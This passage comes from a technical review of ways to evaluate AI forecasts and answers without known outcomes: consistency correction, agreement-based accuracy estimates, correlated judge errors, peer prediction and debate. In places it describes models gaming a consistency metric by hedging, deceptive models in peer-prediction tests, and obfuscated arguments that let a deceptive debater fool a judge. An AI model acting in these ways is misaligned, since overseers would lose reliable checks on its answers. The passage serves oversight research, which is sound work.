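All these correlations compare forecasters with one another, but someone who relies on a single forecast wants to know whether a model's forecasts are more accurate on questions where it doesn't contradict itself. Paleka and colleagues describe a way to generate questions related to a given one and score how consistent the forecasts are, which would allow that comparison. They have also published 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028. Anyone who uses those sets to rank forecasters today is assuming that the correlations from a few months of 2024 also hold over several years.

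### When consistency becomes the target

Calculating the bettor's profit also produces a consistent set of probabilities, which are the prices to which the bettor would move the market. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation become about 45% and 55%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that uses these corrections. It asks GPT-4o mini the original question and one or more related ones, calculates the bettor's prices, and returns the corrected probability for the original question. They ran up to four rounds of correction. Applying all ten relations for four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only three. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds.

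| Relation used for correction | Negation pairs that fail | Average violation, all ten relations | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 53% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation nearly eliminated negation failures, but it made the forecasts less accurate and more than doubled the average violation of the conditional relation, from 0.062 to 0.131. Correcting for expected evidence improved both accuracy and average consistency across all ten relations. Paleka and colleagues conclude that correcting for one relation doesn't reliably improve either accuracy or consistency on the others.

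The forecasts could get worse even though the bettor's profit is guaranteed, because the guarantee covers only the total over the whole set of questions. If a model judges an event well and its negation badly, the correction moves the good forecast towards the bad one. The gain on the negated question more than makes up for the loss on the original one, but the Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions.

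Newer data suggest that models do handle negated questions worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) scored GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, on a set of questions and their negations. The events were the same, so a consistent forecaster would get the same Brier score on both. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and a worse 0.176 on the negations.

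Yuan and colleagues use an election example to show how making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the correct probabilities were 50% and 40%. But if they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it less accurate.

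Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to score well on the measure without forecasting any better. It could pass many of the tests by hedging. Adding relations that a hedger fails would prevent this, but Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain of one precise outcome, such as every share price rising by exactly 150%, is perfectly consistent on any set of questions.

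### Reconciling forecasts with the reasons behind them

Yuan and colleagues tried to make forecasts consistent without losing accuracy. They gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and had it forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, from May to July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each: its negation, a series of increasingly general events, and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, and its answers often contradicted each other. The probabilities of the alternatives should add up to 1, but their total was typically off by almost 0.5 (root mean square).

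They then compared several ways of revising the forecasts:

- Projection makes the smallest changes, in terms of squared distance, that remove every contradiction.
- In the zero-shot method, GPT-5.1 sees the whole set of questions, its earlier forecasts and the rules they must obey, and revises all the forecasts together without any extra training.
- The trained reconciler is a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It reads the related questions, the forecasts and GPT-5.1's reasoning for each one. Its training rewarded accuracy on past questions, penalised contradictions and discouraged large departures from the original forecasts.

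The table shows how each method changed the Brier score and two squared measures of inconsistency, relative to the original forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Negation error | Error in the total for alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Zero-shot GPT-5.1 | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −76% | −21% |
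| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −89% | −90% |
| Reconciler without the reasoning | −2.7% | −85% | −87% |
| Reconciler without related questions | −8.9% | −72% | −57% |
| Reconciler without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −67% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with the reasoning | −5.8% | −22% | −19% |

Of the two methods that removed every contradiction, one made the forecasts more accurate and the other made them less accurate. The trained reconciler left some contradictions, but its forecasts were more accurate than those of either method. Its Brier score was 0.138, compared with 0.152 for the original forecasts (lower is better).

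Very little of the reconciler's gain in accuracy seems to come from consistency. It was just as accurate without the penalty for contradictions, and about as accurate when it was given ten runs of the same question instead of related questions. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement, and was the only one of the three changes that made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. The simple average of ten runs was also not significantly less accurate than the full reconciler. Yuan and colleagues say that the penalty, the related questions and the reasoning are all necessary to improve accuracy and consistency together, and the table supports that.

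The difference between consistency and accuracy is even clearer in the two untrained uses of GPT-5.1. With the rules but no reasoning, it removed every contradiction but became less accurate. It became more accurate when it used the reasoning and answered one question at a time, though this removed only about a fifth of the inconsistency.

The results of averaging ten runs suggest that consistency and accuracy go together partly because random variation reduces both. It adds its variance to the expected Brier score and makes a forecast disagree with the forecast for the negated question. A model whose forecasts vary less therefore does better on both measures, even if it has no more information about the world. Averaging ten independent runs reduces the variance by 90%. It reduced the negation error by 76%, so most of that error was probably due to chance. It reduced the error in the total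 probability of the alternatives by only 21%, so most of that inconsistency would persist however many runs someone averaged.

The reconciler also needs known outcomes to train on. Its training used the outcomes of earlier ForecastBench questions so that it could learn how much weight to give different kinds of reasoning. For questions whose outcomes nobody ever learns, a developer would have to train it on other questions and hope that what it learns carries over.

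### Asking related questions together

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more favourable picture of consistency. It presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on events from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model receives a whole event, such as who will win the basketball championship, and makes a forecast for every possible answer. The paper reports that most models correctly handle mutually exclusive outcomes and cases where one event includes another, and it calls this ability largely mature.

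That verdict is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's totals for alternatives, unless the way the questions are asked affects consistency. A model that sees all the teams at once can use simple arithmetic to make their chances add up to 1, while a model that sees one team per session has to arrive at compatible numbers separately. The two studies also differ in other ways, such as Prophet Arena's practice of showing models current market prices. Those prices are already close to consistent, so a model could make its forecasts consistent by copying them.

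The zero-shot test by Yuan and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because it used the same model and the same questions. When GPT-5.1 saw the related questions together with the rules, its contradictions disappeared, but its Brier score worsened from 0.152 to 0.158. A consistency check would have flagged many of the original forecasts and none of the revised ones, although the revised ones were less accurate on average. Someone who needs a usable set of probabilities may still prefer to ask for them together. An evaluator who wants to find errors through contradictions should ask the questions in separate sessions, as Andrews and Sarkar did in their main test. They did this to imitate ordinary use, where related questions come from different people in unconnected conversations.

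A model's consistency score depends on the prompt, even when the questions are asked in separate sessions. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding a relevant news headline made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent, and that irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit from betting against its forecasts tenfold. Two models' consistency scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions in the same format.

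## Comparing the answers of several models

Two models that give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right, so disagreement between models exposes errors just as a contradiction within one model's answers does. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both may be right or both wrong. Under one strong assumption, though, the rates at which three models agree reveal how accurate each one is.

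### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The assumption is that the models err independently. If one model gets a question wrong, another is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. Two models agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, their agreement rate is

A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The formula gets simpler if we replace each accuracy with the model's edge over guessing, e = 2p − 1. The edge is 0 for a model that flips a coin and 1 for a model that is always right. Then

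2A₁₂ − 1 = e₁e₂

Three models form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown edges. The solution for the first model is

e₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose nobody has marked the answers, but models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of their edges are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Model 1's squared edge is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 and 0.4 for models 2 and 3, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

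The same equations have a second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because three models that are usually wrong agree exactly as often as three that are usually right. Ruling it out requires assuming that the models do better than guessing. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of verdicts by AI judges, similarly chooses the solution that better fits the majority vote.

The idea comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimated the error rates of individual observers in medical records when a patient's true response was not available. The model allows more than two possible answers and estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it can represent an observer who is good at confirming a symptom but bad at ruling it out. The algorithm can start from the majority's answers. It estimates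 each observer's error rates as if those answers were right, uses the rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes the same procedure for computer classifiers, again assuming that they err independently.

Later researchers looked for versions that were faster or used more information. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the covariance between the predictions of each pair of classifiers. Each covariance is a product of one number per classifier, like the product of edges above, so the method can estimate many accuracies at once. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses groups of three to speed up weak supervision, in which noisy automatic rules label training data. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled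 Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement with logical rules like those used in consistency checks, such as the rule that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. On four real datasets, its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy.

### When the models are wrong together

Now suppose the three models all give the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions and behave as before on the rest. Their agreement rates rise to 79.2%, 72.8% and 69.6%. The formula then gives estimated accuracies of 91%, 85% and 78%, but the true accuracies have fallen to 72%, 64% and 56%.

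In the last column of the table, the shared fifth instead consists of easy questions that all three models get right.

| Model | Estimate from agreement | True accuracy if the shared answers are wrong | True accuracy if the shared answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 72% | 92% |
| 2 | 85% | 64% | 84% |
| 3 | 78% | 56% | 76% |

The agreement rates are the same in both cases, so the estimates are too, but the estimates are nearly correct in one case and about 20 percentage points too high in the other. Asking more questions of the same kind would not help. Adding a fourth model would give six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies, and a mismatch among the rates could show that the errors were not independent, but not whether the shared answers were right.

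Models can also violate the assumption without sharing any misconception. If every model gets the easy half of the questions right and guesses on the hard half, each has an accuracy of 75%. The formula gives 85% because it treats agreement on the easy questions as a sign of general skill.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show how little agreement reveals once errors can depend on each other in any way. Suppose several models judge whether a system's answers are correct, and let θ be the share that really are correct, which is the system's accuracy. For every pattern of verdicts, such as "yes, yes, no",

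P(pattern) = θ · P(pattern | correct) + (1 − θ) · P(pattern | wrong)

An evaluator sees only the left side. The judges may be useless, meaning that every pattern is equally common for correct and wrong answers, and then any accuracy from 0 to 100% fits the data perfectly. Assuming that correct answers attract at least as many approvals as wrong ones doesn't narrow the range, because the numbers could still be equal.

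Outside information narrows the range of possible accuracies. Suppose tests on other questions show that the panel accepts at least 90% of correct answers and rejects at least 80% of wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of the system's answers, then by Chen and colleagues' bounds the system's accuracy is between (0.6 + 0.8 − 1)/0.8 = 50% and 0.6/0.9 = 67%. These bounds hold no matter how strongly the judges' errors depend on each other. However, the 90% and 80% figures have to come from questions with known answers, and they must also hold for the questions without known answers.

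*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead uses a statistical model in which each judge's vote can depend on the other judges' votes as well as on the correct answer. This replaces the assumption that votes are independent with an assumption about how they depend on each other. The new assumption is probably more realistic, but it is just as hard to verify without an answer key.

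### How often models share errors

Researchers can measure shared errors only on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. It used data from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

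Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

Models also tend to fail on the same questions, which adds to the problem of identical mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they err independently and choose wrong options at random, about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If their errors instead cluster on hard questions, so that both are wrong on 14% of all questions, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, about 10% of the answers they agree on are wrong, even though each model is still right on 80% of questions.

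Random choice is a low baseline for how often models share a wrong answer, because a well-written exam question has a wrong option that tempts both people and models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes that models also favour certain positions in a list of options, and allows for this when testing whether GPT-4.1 and Claude models share mistakes. Its comparison covers only 46 questions, so its evidence of shared, confident errors is tentative. On at least one question, every model gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. This could mean that the key was wrong.

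If most models agree on a wrong answer, a majority vote will select it, whatever the reason for their agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

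Sometimes all the models agree on a wrong answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems to four models, and all four answered 172 of them incorrectly. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that its panel gave the same wrong answer to six of 198 science questions, and considered four of these cases genuine. In each of the four, the models had followed the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting an enthalpy of formation per mole on a chemistry question. The mistakes came from reading the problem the same way, whereas arithmetic slips would have produced different numbers.

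### Models as judges of other models

Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model marks another's answers. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake, and rejects a correct answer if its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Underrating is the more worrying effect for superhuman systems, because a judge would mark down a better system on the questions where that system had surpassed the judge.

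Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and err independently, agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 75%, the excess is about 10 of the roughly 35 percentage points between 65% and complete agreement, which gives a similarity of about 0.28. The published measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

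Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. More capable models also made more similar mistakes.

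All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. So when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, instead of 8%. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Across all six leading models in the study, error correlations averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three models from Google.

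Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the three leading models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss, with nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

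A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. Hossain and colleagues raised the number to 3.8 by adding five small models to their six leading ones, but the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The effective number is most useful for working out how much evidence a set of votes provides. In one comparison, a test that counted every judge's vote as separate evidence found one kind of response significantly better in 79% of samples. The figure was 52% when the test counted each question only once.

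Errors in the answer key could explain part of the correlation among the strongest judges. If the key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose judges are right 94.7% of the time and err independently, but 3% of the answers in the key are wrong. The judges would then score about 92%, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.32. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of a faulty key by flipping up to 10% of its labels at random, and the correlation among the small models rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those models were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels changed little. Bad labels would matter far more for judges that are wrong on only 8%.

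### Testing a correlation of 0.77

Models' errors appear to be even more strongly related when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models. The paper concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

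Much of that correlation comes from the definition of error. Both models' errors on a question include the same outcome, so they tend to move together even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 100% for every event. If half the events happen, the outcomes contribute a variance of 0.25 to both forecasters' errors, and each forecaster's picks add a separate variance of about 0.083. The correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75. If they pick only numbers between 40% and 60%, it rises to 0.99.

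The models were much more accurate than these random forecasters, so a better baseline than 0.75 comes from the human forecasters on Metaculus, the platform that supplied the questions. Their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Suppose the human forecast was the best anyone could make, and each model departed from it independently. With each model's average bias removed, its errors would have a total variance of about 0.16. The models would share about 0.084 of that variance, so their errors would have a correlation of about 0.5.

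The observed 0.77 is clearly higher, so the models probably shared something besides the outcomes. They may have shared mistaken beliefs or only lacked the same information. They saw a title and a background description, while the human forecasters could follow the news.

Spiro's figures also show how far the models disagreed, because the difference between two models' errors on a question equals the difference between their forecasts. The typical gap (root mean square) was about 25 percentage points between GPT-4o and Claude, and almost 30 between Gemini and either of the others. Those gaps are large for models treated as a single oracle. Spiro also compares the correlation between the models' errors with values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but this comparison is fair only if the human study measured errors in the same way.

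A cleaner test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, so that every question in a group has the same outcome. Spiro doesn't report this. The models' average biases are more direct evidence of a shared error, since all three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

The raw correlation is still the right number for predicting how much averaging the three forecasts would improve on using one of them. The improvement would be small, partly because averaging can't remove uncertainty about the outcome itself. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts. Their best combinations used accurate models that differed from one another, and Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its forecasts were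 less like the rest. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to weight the forecasts of several models. The weights correlated with the independence of each model's errors (rank correlation 0.48) but hardly with its individual accuracy (−0.08). Both methods need past outcomes to determine which models to combine.

### Peer prediction

A majority vote requires answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for long explanations. Peer prediction avoids this problem by scoring each answer on how much it helps predict the others. Economists developed it to reward people for honest reports when nobody can verify them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises the original 2005 version by Miller and colleagues, which pays each person according to how well their report predicts a randomly chosen peer's report.

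Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question separately. The scoring then works as follows:

1. One participant serves as the source and another as the target.
2. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's answer.
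3. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. The source's score is ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).
5. The procedure repeats for every pair of participants and every expert, and each participant's final score is its average as a source.

Suppose the target has said that a chemical reaction releases heat, and the expert initially gives this answer a probability of 50%. If the source's answer raises the probability to 80%, the source scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If a misleading answer lowers it to 20%, the source scores ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. An answer too vague to change the probability scores zero.

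When answers are free text, the expert calculates the probability of the target's exact words. Its prompt includes three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how the answers are related. Most of the target's text is reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score more than the final answer does.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this score, so no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to deviate. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting an answer can't add information to it, so a participant can't do better that way. The experts are also scored, on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the target's actual answer, and they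 maximise this score by reporting their real estimates.

The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that before seeing the answers, they agree on how likely every combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. If participants and experts draw their priors at random from the same population, and the priors don't differ too much, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when both groups are large enough.

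Participants can score just as well in other equilibria. If they all said "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes", and the experts knew it, each answer would reveal exactly as much about the others as an honest answer does. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that in the 2005 version, even equilibria with uninformative answers can give scores as high as honesty does. The score used by Qiu and colleagues gives such answers zero on average, but a code that everyone follows still scores as well as the truth.

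### Experiments with peer prediction

Qiu and colleagues tested the score on 37,079 questions with known answers, which they used only to measure the results. In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one sixtieth as many parameters. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

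In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues had honest and deceptive copies of the same model answer questions, and measured how well each kind of score told the copies apart. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. These judges graded finished answers without seeing the models debate. Peer prediction became better at detecting deception as the expert became smaller relative to the participants, including at size ratios above 100. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can work out the target's answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms the weak expert's prediction more and loses more points.

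Detecting deception is easier than detecting error, since an honest model can be wrong. Qiu and colleagues also correlated the scores with whether each answer was correct, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
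| Model as judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong result tend to be low, as Qiu and colleagues point out, so 0.19 is better than it looks. The negative values are a more serious problem. With the largest expert, correct answers scored lower on average than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best, so even this method needs a small set of known answers.

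### Misconceptions that every participant shares

In the theorem, a participant is honest if it reports its own private answer. The proof does not depend on whether that answer is true. A model that reports a falsehood it believes is therefore honest, and its answer helps to predict the other participants' answers if they believe the same falsehood.

Suppose all the participants have learned the same wrong answer, and the expert initially assigns a 60% probability to the target giving it. When a source gives this answer, the probability rises to, say, 90%, and the source scores ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. If a source gives the correct answer instead, the expert may lower the probability of the target's wrong answer to 30%, and the source scores ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69. Training on these scores would push the source that was right towards the shared mistake.

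In principle, a better expert could prevent the penalty. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a correct answer can also help to predict wrong ones. An expert that had learned this would raise its probability for the misconception after reading the correct answer. But participants who repeat the misconception would still earn their reward unless the expert was already certain of what everyone would say, and then participants who answer correctly would earn nothing either.

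Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four, though they didn't plant a shared misconception. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honesty scored higher than deception when one participant was deceptive, but deception scored higher once at least half the group was deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honesty still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. The method could also work in tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and in tests with models from different families. It therefore measures more than similarity to the majority, but it can fail when a large enough group gives the same false answers.

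How well the method works also depends on the subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical domains, 0.75 for physics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues don't establish why. Widespread misconceptions could produce this pattern, since models can pick up the same false belief about general knowledge from the same texts.

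## Having models question and oppose each other before a judge

One model can test another's answer by asking what else would have to be true if the answer were correct. Suppose a model claims that a composer's opera opened in Vienna in 1790. An examining model asks when the composer was born, where he or she lived in 1790 and who conducted the first night. A birth year of 1788 would contradict the claim, so the examiner would reject it. Cohen and colleagues tried this procedure, called cross-examination, on language models in *LM vs LM* (2023).

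Cross-examination is a kind of consistency check in which the examiner chooses questions to suit the claim, so nobody has to specify in advance how the answers should relate to each other. As with other consistency checks, a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and made-up answers will pass if they are consistent. The examiner can also miss a contradiction or report one that isn't there.

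### Questions that expose errors at a known rate

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks for details and checks the replies. In a good interactive proof, the verifier usually accepts a true claim if the prover is honest, and rarely accepts a false one, whatever the prover replies.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply this idea to a person who questions a language model. Suppose the model claims that a conference schedule meets all of its J requirements. If the person checks one requirement at random against fixed records, the check catches a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is. With 50 requirements, that may be only 2%. Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication is much stronger, because each run catches a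 wrong product at least half the time. To check that A times B equals C, the verifier multiplies both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B.

People make slips, so extra tests have a cost. Suppose someone carries out each of Freivalds' tests correctly 98% of the time, and rejects the claim as soon as one test fails. Even if every slip favours the wrong verdict, the probabilities are:

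| Number of tests | False claim passes (at most) | True claim passes (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

The calculation requires knowing how likely each question is to expose an error, and for most questions that people ask a chatbot, that likelihood is unknown. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't count requests for clarification as evidence. Their simulations used a second language model as the verifier. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

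In an arrangement called consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a judge questions it. Its weakness is that the consultant controls most of what the judge learns. In the 2023 experiments by Michael and others that introduced the term, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

### Debate, round by round

In debate, two models defend opposite answers in alternating statements, and a judge decides which one wins. Each model faces an opponent that gains by pointing out what a consultant would hide. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

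The judge may only have to settle a tiny part of the dispute. Suppose eight invoices add up to 930 dollars, but model A claims the total is 980 and model B disputes this. The judge doesn't have time to read all the invoices, so the rules require A to split each disputed total into two parts and B to choose which part to dispute next.

| Round | Model A's claim | Model B disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices 1–4 total 465, invoices 5–8 total 515 | Invoices 5–8 |
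| 2 | Invoices 5–6 total 235, invoices 7–8 total 280 | Invoices 7–8 |
| 3 | Invoice 7 is for 180, invoice 8 is for 100 | Invoice 8 |

The judge opens invoice 8, finds that it is for 50 dollars and rules against A. In each round, the judge also checks that A's two figures add up to the total in dispute. Two correct figures can't add up to a false total, so if the total is false, B can always find a false figure to dispute. If A had told the truth, every figure would have been correct, and B's objections would have ended at an invoice that proved A right. A dispute over a million invoices would take only 20 rounds.

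When a debater makes a vague claim, they can change what they meant once the opponent attacks it, which makes it harder to identify exactly where the two disagree. Direct questions can prevent this. In late 2019, OpenAI researchers took up cross-examination in their work on debate, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup*.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues compared the questions a judge can settle with and without debaters. They modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If someone supplies a solution that is easy to check, such as a completed sudoku, the judge can settle questions in the larger class NP. With a debate of polynomially many steps, it can settle every question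 in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is who wins from a given Go position under perfect play, when the number of turns is limited. Two models can debate this by playing the game out, and the judge only has to score the final board.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the structure as a formula. An answer y to a question x is correct exactly when

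∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ ∀c₄ … v(x, y, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, …) = true

Here v is the judge's decision after reading the whole debate. The formula means that the answer's defender has an opening argument c₁ such that, for every reply c₂, there is a further argument c₃, and so on until the judge accepts. Only a defender of the correct answer can always win.

The theorem assumes that the judge applies v without mistakes and that both debaters play optimally, with no limit on their computing power. An honest debater might need an astronomical amount of computation to find the winning argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation to earn the higher expected reward. But as Lechner and colleagues point out, a winning strategy may still be hard to find through training,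 even if it exists and takes little computation to run.

They also doubt that the main advantage of superhuman systems will be computing power, and think it is more likely to be knowledge of facts about the world that people haven't learned. That would weaken the analogy with the theorem. The judge can settle the dispute over invoices by checking a document that anyone can read, but may be unable to look up the fact that would settle a dispute about an untested drug.

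### Flaws that neither side can find

Model B won the dispute over the invoices because in every round it could identify the false figure. In other debates, a debater may recognize that an argument is wrong but be unable to locate the flaw, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose model A claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. In fact the number is the product of two different 300-digit primes, so exactly one of the million claims is false. Model B can use a fast test to find out that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't produce a divisor. To find the false claim, B would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that at this size with ordinary computers. If B picks a range at random, it has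 a one in a million chance of being right.

In this case, B could show the judge the result of the fast test, but other bad arguments may have no such test. If the judge requires B to identify the flaw, the judge will accept false claims, but if B can win just by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, the judge will reject every long argument, including the true ones. Model A doesn't have to locate the flaw either, so the deception takes very little work.

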